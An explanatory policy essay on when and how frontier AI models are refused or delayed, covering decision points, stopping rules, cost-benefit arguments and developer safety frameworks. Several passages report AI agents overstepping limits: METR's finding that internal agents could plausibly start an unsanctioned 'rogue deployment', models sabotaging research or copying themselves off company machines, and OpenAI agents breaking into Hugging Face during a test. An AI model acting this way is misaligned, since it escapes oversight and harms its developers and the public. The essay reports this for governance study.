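# Refusing or delaying AI models: the arguments and the mechanisms

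## The decisions that can be refused, and who makes them

Refusing an AI model means deciding not to train, use or release it, or withdrawing it after release. A delay is a refusal that ends on a set date or when the developer has met some condition. Most of these decisions fall to the frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their systems write software, do scientific work and find security flaws, and the same abilities could help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen. Many plans for keeping such systems safe depend on somebody refusing a model that looks too dangerous.

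Today the developer usually decides whether to refuse or delay a model. Outside evaluators test models and report what they find. METR, an American non-profit, takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, does similar work. Regulators, such as the European Union's AI Office, enforce developers' legal duties and can stop only what the law allows them to.

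### From the training run to the public download

A decision point is a stage at which someone can still stop a model. In this section, an imaginary model called Larch passes through each one.

Larch begins as a plan and a budget. In pretraining, the first stage, thousands of chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the model's weights until it predicts text well. The weights are the numerical parameters that define how a model behaves, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). A refusal before the run starts is complete, because there is no Larch for anyone to steal or misuse. The executives who allot the chips normally decide whether to start the run, together with the research leads who asked for the chips. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* urges developers to forecast what a model will be able to do and to avoid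 building one that their safeguards could not handle. Companies sometimes hold back this early. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of a recent model to strengthen its security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

After the training run, Larch is a file of weights. METR regards training as much less reversible than use because a company can stop using a model, but the weights can still be stolen for as long as the company keeps them. Deleting them would remove that risk, and the company would also lose everything it spent on the run.

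The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which Larch repeatedly attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. It now runs code and uses tools, so it can do damage while still in training. The company can halt a run and continue later from a saved copy, which makes this a practical point to pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in such training for the company's latest models intended for deployment, and a longer hold on its largest planned run. Research leaders usually make decisions of that size, but less senior staff may have the power to stop a single run. At OpenAI, the monitoring system sends highest-priority alerts to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A pause does not undo what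 a model has already done outside its training environment, such as breaking into another company's servers.

Before the public hears of Larch, the developer's own staff start working with it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Staff may ask Larch to write the company's code, run its experiments and help build the next model. At the extreme, this becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement. Research managers can often open a model to colleagues with far less formality than a public launch requires, but this has begun to change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra mentions an evaluation of the model's behaviour that can block internal use. The company can also shut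 off access after granting it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI did this with a model for long-running tasks, then restored limited access after building new tests and monitoring. Shutting off access does not remove the code Larch has already written from the company's systems or undo its contribution to the next model.

Larch then goes to a few outside customers. They send requests over the internet, through an API, to the developer's machines, where the weights stay. GPT-2, an early OpenAI text model, is the standard precedent for releasing a model in stages, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) treats it as the canonical example of using time as a policy tool. The gap between stages can be short. GPT-6 Astra went first to selected organisations, with wider access to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome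 to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A developer can also withhold one ability and release the rest, as OpenAI did when it kept Astra's strongest cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

Company leaders normally decide whether to release a model, often on the advice of an internal safety committee. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds the level the company itself considers acceptable, unless further safeguards bring the risk down. Recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group inform the written justification.

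With general release, anyone with an account can use Larch. The developer still has considerable control because every request passes through its machines. It can add hidden instructions to each request and filter what goes in and comes out. *AI governance challenges part 2*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes both tools and warns that motivated users get round them, sometimes with only a cleverly worded prompt. If the filters fail badly enough, the developer can take the model down, which ends misuse through that channel. Users keep whatever they have already obtained, however, such as a working attack on a piece of software. Other businesses have also built products on Larch by this stage, so withdrawing it hurts people who did nothing wrong.

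Many frontier models go no further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places release options on a spectrum from models that outsiders cannot access, through hosted ones such as Anthropic's Claude 4, to open-weight ones such as Meta's Llama 4, which anyone can download and run. If Larch's developer publishes the weights, it loses its power to refuse. The previous year's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that there is no way to roll back all existing copies or ensure that they all receive a safety update. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that was found after release to be capable of producing child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually withdrew it, but it still circulates widely.

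Open weights can still be the right choice, because they let outsiders inspect and adapt a model on their own machines. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tying the degree of openness to demonstrated safety rather than to ideology. But publishing the weights is the only decision about Larch that the developer cannot even partly reverse, so it needs the most evidence beforehand.

In practice, these stages overlap and repeat. Staff use early versions while reinforcement learning continues, and developers often retrain a model after releasing it. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before development* adds that agents that keep learning while in use would have no finished training phase to inspect.

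### A model that stays inside

If the developer decides not to release Larch, strangers cannot misuse it through the company's service. METR agrees that testing before release can prevent many harms. But the company still has the model and probably still uses it.

METR describes what can go wrong while a model is kept internal. A thief may copy the weights. An employee may use the model for private ends without anyone outside the company knowing it exists. Or the model, working as an agent, may pursue goals that nobody gave it, sabotage research or copy itself to machines the company does not control. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledged to Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe. CFG cites the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA as proof that an undeployed model can get out. But Meta was already sending the weights to approved researchers when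 they leaked in 2023, so the leak is better evidence that shared weights are hard to contain than that weights can be stolen from a company that keeps them locked up.

The evidence about agents is better. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the evaluator METR obtained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used and monitored them. The danger it examined was a "rogue deployment", meaning agents that operate without any person knowing about them or having allowed them. It asked whether the companies' agents had the means to start one, as well as a motive and an opportunity. METR concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small deployment but lacked the means to make it highly robust, and it expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. METR did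 not claim that any such deployment had happened, but its conclusion means the risk was worth measuring before any of those models reached the public.

Internal use may even be riskier than public release. Stix and colleagues point out that a model inside the company may run with different safeguards and permissions from its public version, that insiders have privileged access to it, and that the company uses it for especially valuable work, above all AI research. Outsiders see little of this. When a public model misbehaves, users complain and the company often fixes it, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds no comparable outside pressure on internal use. The paper contrasts this with medicine, where drug companies must give the American regulator, the FDA, detailed trial protocols and results before and during testing.

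California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now all require developers to give regulators some information about their internal use of models. Even so, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) judges the public and policymakers ill-equipped to measure the risks. OpenAI's framework covers the models it has deployed externally, but covers internal ones only in some cases, where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight.

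A company may also withhold a model for selfish reasons. Stix and colleagues expect developers to reserve their best systems for themselves, since a model that automates AI research helps the leading company extend its lead. Outsiders cannot tell such a company from a cautious one, so a decision not to release a model is poor evidence of restraint unless the company also limits internal use.

### The five parts of a working refusal

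Whatever the decision point, a refusal needs five things in order to hold.

1. A trigger, which is the finding or event that sets the refusal off. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company policies with conditions for halting both development and deployment, typically linked to a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards or a stop. A trigger can be cautious: in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused some internal work on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached such a level. AI Lab Watch's *What AI companies should do* recommends fixing responses to warning signs in advance. A rule of this kind, which states what finding halts a model and what allows work to resume, is a stopping rule.

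2. A decider, meaning a person or body whose "no" the people running the model must obey. An adviser is not a decider. For internal use, Stix and colleagues propose a dedicated oversight board, with a technical team to carry out the monitoring.

3. A burden of proof, which settles who must make the case when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's 30-minute rule puts it on those who want to continue. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same view of development and deployment generally: developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough. They can do so with a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case cannot rule out dangers that nobody has thought of, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*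 (2026) warns that relying on one may create a false sense of safety.

4. Enforcement, or whatever makes the decision stick. It may be a legal penalty or a technical switch. OpenAI's Control Room, which Inc. Russia described in November 2026, lets the company track the computing jobs that models run internally and stop them quickly. METR had nothing like that in its risk assessment, where any participant could leave silently before approving the use of its non-public information.

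5. A condition for resuming, in terms that someone can check. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August 2026 after putting new safety and security requirements in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company both set those requirements and judged that it had met them.

Two weeks before Larch is due to launch, a tester watches it break into a replica of a hospital network without help. In a company with all five parts, a written rule covers this finding, and the head of safety stops the launch. The product team must then show that its safeguards block the attack. Engineers lock the release system until an outside team has tried the break-in again and failed.

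Without a trigger, the tester's report is filed with other worrying results and the launch date doesn't change. If nobody is the decider, the safety team and the product team each assume the other will decide, and Larch is released by default. If the burden of proof isn't assigned, the product team will ask for evidence that an attack on a real hospital would succeed, which nobody can responsibly produce. If the head of safety refuses the launch only in an email, an engineer working from the old schedule might still switch Larch on for customers. And if the launch is stopped but nobody writes down what would have to change before it resumes, a competitor might bring out something similar six weeks later and the chief executive might order the release with the flaw still there.

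## The argument that safety plans need someone able to refuse, and the case against delay

A safety test has value only if at least one of its possible results would change what somebody does. Larch's developer would waste its money by paying a tester to find out whether the model can break into a hospital network if the launch would go ahead on the same day with the same safeguards whatever the answer. Decision theorists define a test's value as the difference between the outcome they expect if people choose after seeing the result and the outcome they expect if people choose without it. That difference is zero if people would make the same choice whatever the result.

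A developer that gets a bad test result could stop the launch, repair the flaw or warn the hospitals. But some flaws have no quick repair, and then the test is useful only to the extent that somebody can hold the model back. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom models a developer that tests a system repeatedly without knowing how dangerous it is. In this model, the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing, which a fixed launch date doesn't allow. Bostrom adds that the tests' value depends crucially on whether decision-makers are "willing and able" to let the results affect deployment.

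The argument for a power of refusal can then go in five steps.

1. Some models will be dangerous enough that holding them back for a time is better than going ahead on schedule.
2. Tests and other evidence will sometimes reveal this before any harm happens.
3. Where a flaw has no quick repair, that evidence prevents harm only if someone can hold the model back.
4. A company deciding for itself will sometimes go ahead when society would be better off waiting, because outsiders would suffer most of the harm.
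5. So a safety plan that relies on testing needs somebody who can refuse a model, and who takes account of more than the company's own losses.

The conclusion that safety plans need someone able to refuse does not settle how often anyone should do so. People can accept it even if they expect dangerous models to be rare or think most delays are a mistake.

### The company's share of the loss

The following invented numbers illustrate the fourth premise. Releasing a model today carries a 1% chance of a $500 billion loss, so the expected loss is $5 billion. A delay would cut the chance to 0.4% and the expected loss to $2 billion, but would cost $2 billion. Society would spend $2 billion to reduce its expected loss by $3 billion, so it should wait.

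If the decision belonged to a company that would bear only 10% of the loss but the whole cost of the delay, waiting would save the company $0.3 billion and cost it $2 billion. It would therefore release the model, even if nobody there was reckless or wrong about the risk. Waiting would pay only if the company bore more than two-thirds of the loss. The reason for outside pressure is the gap between that share and the 10% it would bear.

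In general, a company that bears a share *s* of a loss *L* gains from waiting when *s* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* is greater than the cost of the delay, where *p*₀ is the chance of the loss without the delay and *p*₁ is the chance with it. Society as a whole bears the entire loss, so its *s* is 1. Changing the numbers can reverse the company's decision or society's.

| What changes | Society saves | Company saves | Delay costs | Society should | Company will |
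|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3bn | $0.3bn | $2bn | wait | release |
| The delay costs twice as much | $3bn | $0.3bn | $4bn | release | release |
| The delay cuts the risk only to 0.8% | $1bn | $0.1bn | $2bn | release | release |
| The risk is 10%, and the delay cuts it to 4% | $30bn | $3bn | $2bn | wait | wait |
| The loss is $5 trillion, and the company is worth $100bn | $30bn | $0.6bn | $2bn | wait | release |

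If the danger is large and the company can pay for the damage, even a selfish company waits. The last row is more troubling because a company can't lose more than it is worth, so beyond that point a bigger disaster gives it no further reason to be careful. This also limits what liability can achieve.

The table leaves out what customers lose while they wait. If a delay cost them $5 billion on top of the company's $2 billion, release would be better for society in the first row too, and the company's self-interest would lead it to the right choice. A delay lowers the risk only if people use the time. In *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, Noahpinion suggests that slower development might allow, for example, tighter security around biology labs and better alignment, meaning AI systems that behave as people intend.

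*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) derives the same gap more formally, using a model of a firm choosing how widely to deploy an AI system that could suffer a security breach. If outsiders lose *e* dollars for every dollar the firm loses, a planner acting for society gives the security burden 1 + *e* times the weight the firm does. For a firm that bears 10% of the loss, *e* is 9, so the planner gives the burden ten times the weight and deploys the system no more widely than the firm would, and often less. A regulator that can limit deployment but can't make the firm improve its defences has to rely more on those limits, so delay partly substitutes for safeguards it can't require.

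Because the company bears only 10% of any loss, it also spends too little on testing. Suppose one model in ten has a flaw that makes the $500 billion disaster 10% likely, while the other nine are harmless, so the average risk is still 1%. Waiting cuts the flawed model's risk to 4%. Without a test, society's best choice is to delay every model, at an expected cost of $4 billion each, counting both the delay and the remaining risk. With a perfect test, it would delay only the flawed models and the average cost would fall to $2.2 billion, so the test is worth $1.8 billion per model to society. Without the test, the company would release every model and expect to lose $0.5 billion on each. With the test, it would delay the flawed models and reduce its average expected loss to $0.4 billion, so it would pay at most $0.1 billion per model for the test.

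*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the limiting case, in which companies' spending on verification falls towards the minimum feasible as their exposure to liability approaches zero. Competition can weaken the incentive further. In the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt every competitor equally does not affect when they deploy.

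### Overruling the companies or slowing them down

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe that building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would almost certainly kill everyone. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they write that a plan to prevent the disaster "is no plan at all" if it fails when Sam Altman of OpenAI or the head of Google objects. They expect company heads to object loudly to any plan that would work.

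They also think that no chief executive could solve the problem by stopping alone. They argue that if Altman tried to close OpenAI tomorrow, OpenAI and Microsoft would oppose him and might well replace him. If OpenAI did close, another company or country would carry on. They therefore want a globally coordinated halt, planned with people who understand chips, data centres and how to monitor foreign compliance. AI executives also don't strike them as honest enough to make deals with, though they would like to be wrong.

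One can accept their point about consent without sharing their forecast. Preventing a harm shouldn't require the agreement of a company that bears a tenth of it, whether the disaster would kill everyone or cost $500 billion. Their claim about the lone chief executive is more convincing for a permanent stop than for a short one, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI tried to stop for good. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November 2026, the day it announced that its pretraining delay would last at least six weeks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Share prices move for many reasons, but investors showed no sign of punishing the company. OpenAI, however, described its September pause as having a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

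Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends a more moderate version. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk of disaster isn't fixed but depends on how developers train and inspect their models, and on whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Development would continue in the meantime. He considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Anthropic's own delay follows this pattern. Smaller research projects continued, though the company also postponed the general release of some advanced models, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

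A company that is willing, but not required, to hold back a model still decides for itself, so the gap between its losses and society's remains. Amodei has moved towards supporting a requirement. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, called for a government power to block or reverse the release of unsafe models, much as aviation regulators can ground a plane. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by November he also wanted regulators to be able to block training and internal use.

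The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of these proposals but doubts that they have enough force behind them. He points out that the major developers already test their models before release, and that requiring the tests by law doesn't settle what happens after a bad result. He also finds no explanation in Amodei's essay of how Anthropic would recognise that it could no longer build AI safely, or why it would then stop. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over the future, but that promise, like Anthropic's, depends on the judgement of people who would lose a great deal by keeping it.

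### What waiting costs

Bostrom makes the most ambitious case against long delays, comparing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths. If people alive today have 40 years left on average, and success would give them 1,400, launching immediately raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone is below 97%.

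That result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success brought only 20 extra years, the same formula would give a limit of 33%. The result also assumes a choice between launching now and never. When Bostrom allows for delaying the launch while safety improves, the best delay is (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)] years. Here *p*₀ is the risk of catastrophe today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the bracketed expression is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

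If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the formula makes an immediate launch best for any starting risk below about 19%. The best delay is eight months at a starting risk of 20% and more than nine years at 50%. If the risk starts at 50% but falls by only 1% a year, the best delay is zero again, because the added safety would be too small to make up for the deaths during the delay. Bostrom finds that never launching is best when catastrophe is near-certain and safety work makes almost no progress. On that assumption he agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares, so much of their dispute is over how likely disaster is and how quickly research can reduce the risk.

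They also differ over whose lives count. Bostrom's calculation includes only people who already exist, and their death rate of 2.5% a year weighs heavily against waiting. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) instead aims to minimise the chance of losing humanity altogether. It estimates that the background risk of that is 0.003% a year, while each extra year of alignment research cuts AI risk by about 1%, and concludes that even a delay of 1,000 years would add little background risk. The paper allows that an early superintelligence might reduce the total risk if other new technologies are more dangerous than AI or becoming more so. All these figures are rough guesses, but 2.5% is more than 800 times 0.003%, and no plausible correction to either would close that gap. The choice between the two approaches is a moral one, and Bostrom himself wrote, in a discussion of *Optimal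 Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, that he wouldn't argue that his paper's stance is the correct one.

The argument from the daily death toll is much weaker for ordinary models, which nobody expects to end disease. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new model would prevent one death in a thousand from the day of its release. A six-week delay would then lead to about 7,000 deaths that the model would have prevented. If the delay also cut the chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.4%, it would save more lives than it lost only if that disaster would kill more than about 1.2 million people. So delay has a real downside even for an ordinary model, and refusing one over a minor danger could easily do more harm than good.

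Lost growth is a weaker reason to hurry than lost lives, because people who are already rich gain less from each extra dollar. Bostrom cites the economist Charles Jones, who found that the extinction risk worth accepting for faster growth depends heavily on how quickly those gains shrink, and that this risk is much higher if AI also lengthens lives. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) weighs the same trade-off across many scenarios and finds that, even under more conservative assumptions, society spends far too little on reducing existential risk.

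According to Amodei, a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European approval system, partly because regulators assume that candidates often don't work and often have serious safety problems. Critics of slow approval have long argued that regulators have lopsided incentives, because journalists can find the victims of a harmful drug, while the people who die waiting for a good one rarely know that it would have saved them. An AI regulator might well come under the same pressure and refuse too much. However, a bad model can harm people who never used it, and its maker may not be able to recall it, whereas a bad drug mainly harms the patients who take it, and its maker can stop selling it. Amodei wants stricter control of frontier models but faster approval of the drugs they help to discover.

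Other critics think the dangers are too uncertain to act on. In June 2026, Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quoted two of them. Noah Giansiracusa saw no cause for concern in Anthropic's evidence that AI was writing more of the company's code, and Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech called recursive self-improvement a "hype train". Evidence since then has favoured Anthropic on speed, though it doesn't prove that the models are dangerous. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI.

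Uncertainty alone is not a reason to release a model. Suppose experts can't agree whether a model's risk is 0.1% or 1.9%, and both seem equally likely. The average is still 1%, and if waiting would remove the same fraction of the risk in both cases, society should still wait. The disagreement makes a good test more valuable, because its result could change the decision. Uncertainty is a bigger problem for detailed rules. Amodei argues that laws drafted in 2023 or 2024 might have created pointless paperwork while missing the most serious dangers, because nobody yet knew what those dangers would look like. That is a good reason to be careful about writing triggers, but a weak one for having nobody who can refuse.

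False alarms are a stronger objection. Suppose one model in ten has a flaw, as in the earlier example, but each delay costs $10 billion. If the test wrongly fails more than about 22% of harmless models, obeying it costs more than releasing every model. Mistakes also do political damage. Bostrom warns that a pause that comes too early will look pointless and make people less willing to accept a later one, and that unheeded warnings will discredit the people who gave them if no catastrophe follows.

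For this reason, Bostrom would rather move quickly to the point where a superintelligent system could exist and pause there. Researchers could then study the real system and use it to speed up their work, so he expects a month of delay at that point to improve safety more than a month of delay earlier or much later. This conflicts with the case for refusing before training, when there is no trained system to steal. His advice makes sense only if the company can keep the finished system under control while studying it.

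Delay can also postpone defences. Bostrom notes that a pause prolongs exposure to the dangers of existing AI, which a better model might help to counter. There is already evidence for this in cybersecurity. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to Mathur, and Amodei called that number representative of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. But defenders don't need a general release. A developer can give a model to trusted security teams first, as OpenAI did with Astra's strongest cyber capabilities, and keep it from everyone else while those teams fix what they find. The objection is therefore stronger against refusing to train a model than against delaying its public release.

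### Harm that cannot be undone

The simple calculation assumes that gains elsewhere can offset a $500 billion loss. That is reasonable for a company's bad investment, and perhaps for damage that a rich country can repair, but after human extinction there would be no later gains to offset the loss. The case for delay then depends on whether the loss includes all future generations, which more careful probability estimates won't settle. If it does, even a tiny reduction in risk can outweigh any realistic loss from waiting. Counting only people now alive leads to Bostrom's much shorter delays.

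Irreversible harm also makes waiting more valuable than the sum suggests. A developer that waits can still release its model next month, but it can't take back published weights if bad news arrives. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back. Both the company and the regulator can learn from wider use of the technology or just from the passage of time. Wider use risks making a dangerous mistake permanent, while waiting postpones the benefits. The company gives more weight to gains than society does, or less weight to harms, and it may know things the regulator doesn't.

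Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator can get the best worst-case guarantee from an adaptive speed limit. She works out how fast she would scale the technology herself, given her evidence, forbids the company to go faster, and revises the limit as evidence arrives. She doesn't need to know everything the company knows. If the company chooses to go slower, perhaps because it has private reasons to worry, society does at least as well as it would have under her direct control. If the number of possible technology levels is finite, the speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that she would never have reason to abandon later.

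Delay also does irreversible harm, because people die waiting for treatments and a temporary pause may never end. Bostrom imagines decision-makers losing their nerve each time a postponed launch date arrives, like a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. A limit that moves with the evidence offers some protection against this, since good results allow the company to go faster. But the regulator has to be able to see how far the company has gone and stop it there.

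## Company policies that set stopping rules in advance

The largest developers have already written limits for themselves. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the British research organisation GovAI, counts twelve companies with a published framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Most of the frameworks follow the same sequence, ending in a promise to hold a model back if the company can't make it safe enough. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the broadest version of that promise, which raised the question of whether the other companies' promises can be relied on.

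### From a threat to a halt

The company begins by describing a threat in enough detail to test for it, such as a criminal gang with no expert hackers using a model to shut down hospitals. It works out what a model would need to be able to do to make the threat realistic, and makes that ability its capability threshold. Testers then check new models against the threshold. The company stops work only if a model reaches the threshold and its safeguards don't meet the standard the company has set for that level.

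OpenAI's rules on cybersecurity, part of its *Preparedness Framework*, follow this sequence. The company first published the framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. Under the 2025 text, a model counts as "High" if it removes an existing obstacle to large-scale attacks, either by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by finding and exploiting flaws that real attackers could use. A model at the next level, "Critical", can find previously unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, as OpenAI explained when it put Astra at that level.

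Suppose OpenAI built a model called Larch. Testers give it hacking puzzles, then a simulated company network with ordinary defences. In most attempts Larch breaks in, steals passwords and reaches the customer database, so OpenAI's leaders classify it as High. They may keep training it, but they must protect the weights from theft, and they can't release it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The safeguards might include filters that block requests for attacks, and identity checks for security professionals who need fuller access. If hired hackers can still trick Larch into attacking a network after a day's work, OpenAI delays the launch while engineers improve the filters.

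With more training, Larch finds unknown flaws in several up-to-date operating systems and writes working attacks on them overnight. It now counts as Critical. Because it could do serious damage from inside the laboratory, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as on the public version. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards. The framework made clear when the halt would begin but gave no written condition for ending it.

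In August 2026 OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. On 1 September it confirmed the classification and set out the safeguards it thought such a model required, which it had not previously specified. OpenAI had a practical reason to wait, because safeguards designed in 2025 for a model nobody had seen might have been useless. But a company that sets the requirements when it already has the model and plans to launch it has a strong incentive to choose requirements the model can meet.

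The framework has been under revision since then. In July, during a test, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed to pass one safety review before staff could use it for practical work and another before it went to outsiders. OpenAI had also decided that the responsible course was to train frontier models without live internet access.

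### The promise made in Seoul

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put a level's safeguards in place before a model reached that level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

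Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, developed the idea with METR in 2023 and gave it a general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company commits to having certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delaying development or release if necessary to put them in place. Karnofsky hoped that people who disagreed about how likely the danger was could still agree on what to do if it appeared, and that governments would turn the companies' practices into law.

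At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. In the extreme, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them, and the summit created no body that could penalise a company for breaking its commitments.

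Amodei thinks such promises can spread without penalties, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. After a few such messages, he says, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. His evidence is his own experience as an employer, but the frameworks did spread. Williams and Freund add that the frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. They also worry that companies that copied Anthropic's promise could follow it in retreating.

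### What the policies require now

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the Seoul summit. Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, cover dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and the automation of AI research. In the third version, from September 2025, the company extended its safety reviews to some models that only its own staff would use.

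| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Preparedness Framework, April 2025, with stage reviews described in November 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework, third version, September 2025 |
| What the company must stop | Development and deployment of its most capable models, but only in two situations that depend on competitors | Release of a High model, and development of a Critical one, until the safeguards are good enough | Release of a model past a threshold, until an internal body accepts the safety case |
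| Who can let work continue | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with the board and a trust in some cases | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of a safety group | The internal body that reviews the safety case |
| Training | Covered in the same two situations | Covered at Critical | Calls for tighter security around the weights |
| Use by the company's own staff | Requires public analysis of the riskiest models, but no general stop | Requires a safety review first | Requires a safety case for large-scale use of models that could greatly speed up AI research |

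On paper, OpenAI has the firmest rule about training, because a single finding about one model is enough to trigger it. Google DeepMind's rule is firmest at release.

All three companies have left themselves room to do less if their competitors do less. Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, the second version widened this exception to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that it might adopt its own protocols only if others in the field adopted similar ones. Two months later, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce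 the change and conclude that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

So within a year of Seoul, each of these companies had qualified a promise that, as signed, made no exception for competitors.

### What Anthropic removed in version 3.0

Anthropic's new policy took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Williams and Freund, the central change is that Anthropic no longer implies it will pause if it can't keep risks below an acceptable level.

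Anthropic also dropped several more specific promises. It had promised to protect the weights of more capable future models against thieves working for a state, a standard that the think tank RAND calls Security Level 4. Version 3.0 lists this as something the whole industry ought to do. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy sets a higher threshold for automated research and only recommends that developers make such a case when a model reaches it. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, so the dropped promises all concerned future models.

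Anthropic also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy, along with its references to cyber operations, and gave no reason. Cyber operations had never been a formal category, only an ability that Anthropic was assessing. But the timing looks poor, since OpenAI declared its first Critical cyber model about six months later. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, still has no separate threshold for cyber operations.

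In place of the old promises, Anthropic now publishes two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company calls ambitious but achievable, and says are not hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that only staff can use, and gives the company's reasons for believing the benefits justify it. If Anthropic concluded in a Risk Report that AI was imposing a high risk on the world, it could still carry on, but it would have to explain how its models compared with competitors' and what it had done to encourage regulation. If its decision relied largely on the argument that others were already creating the danger, the report would need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company.

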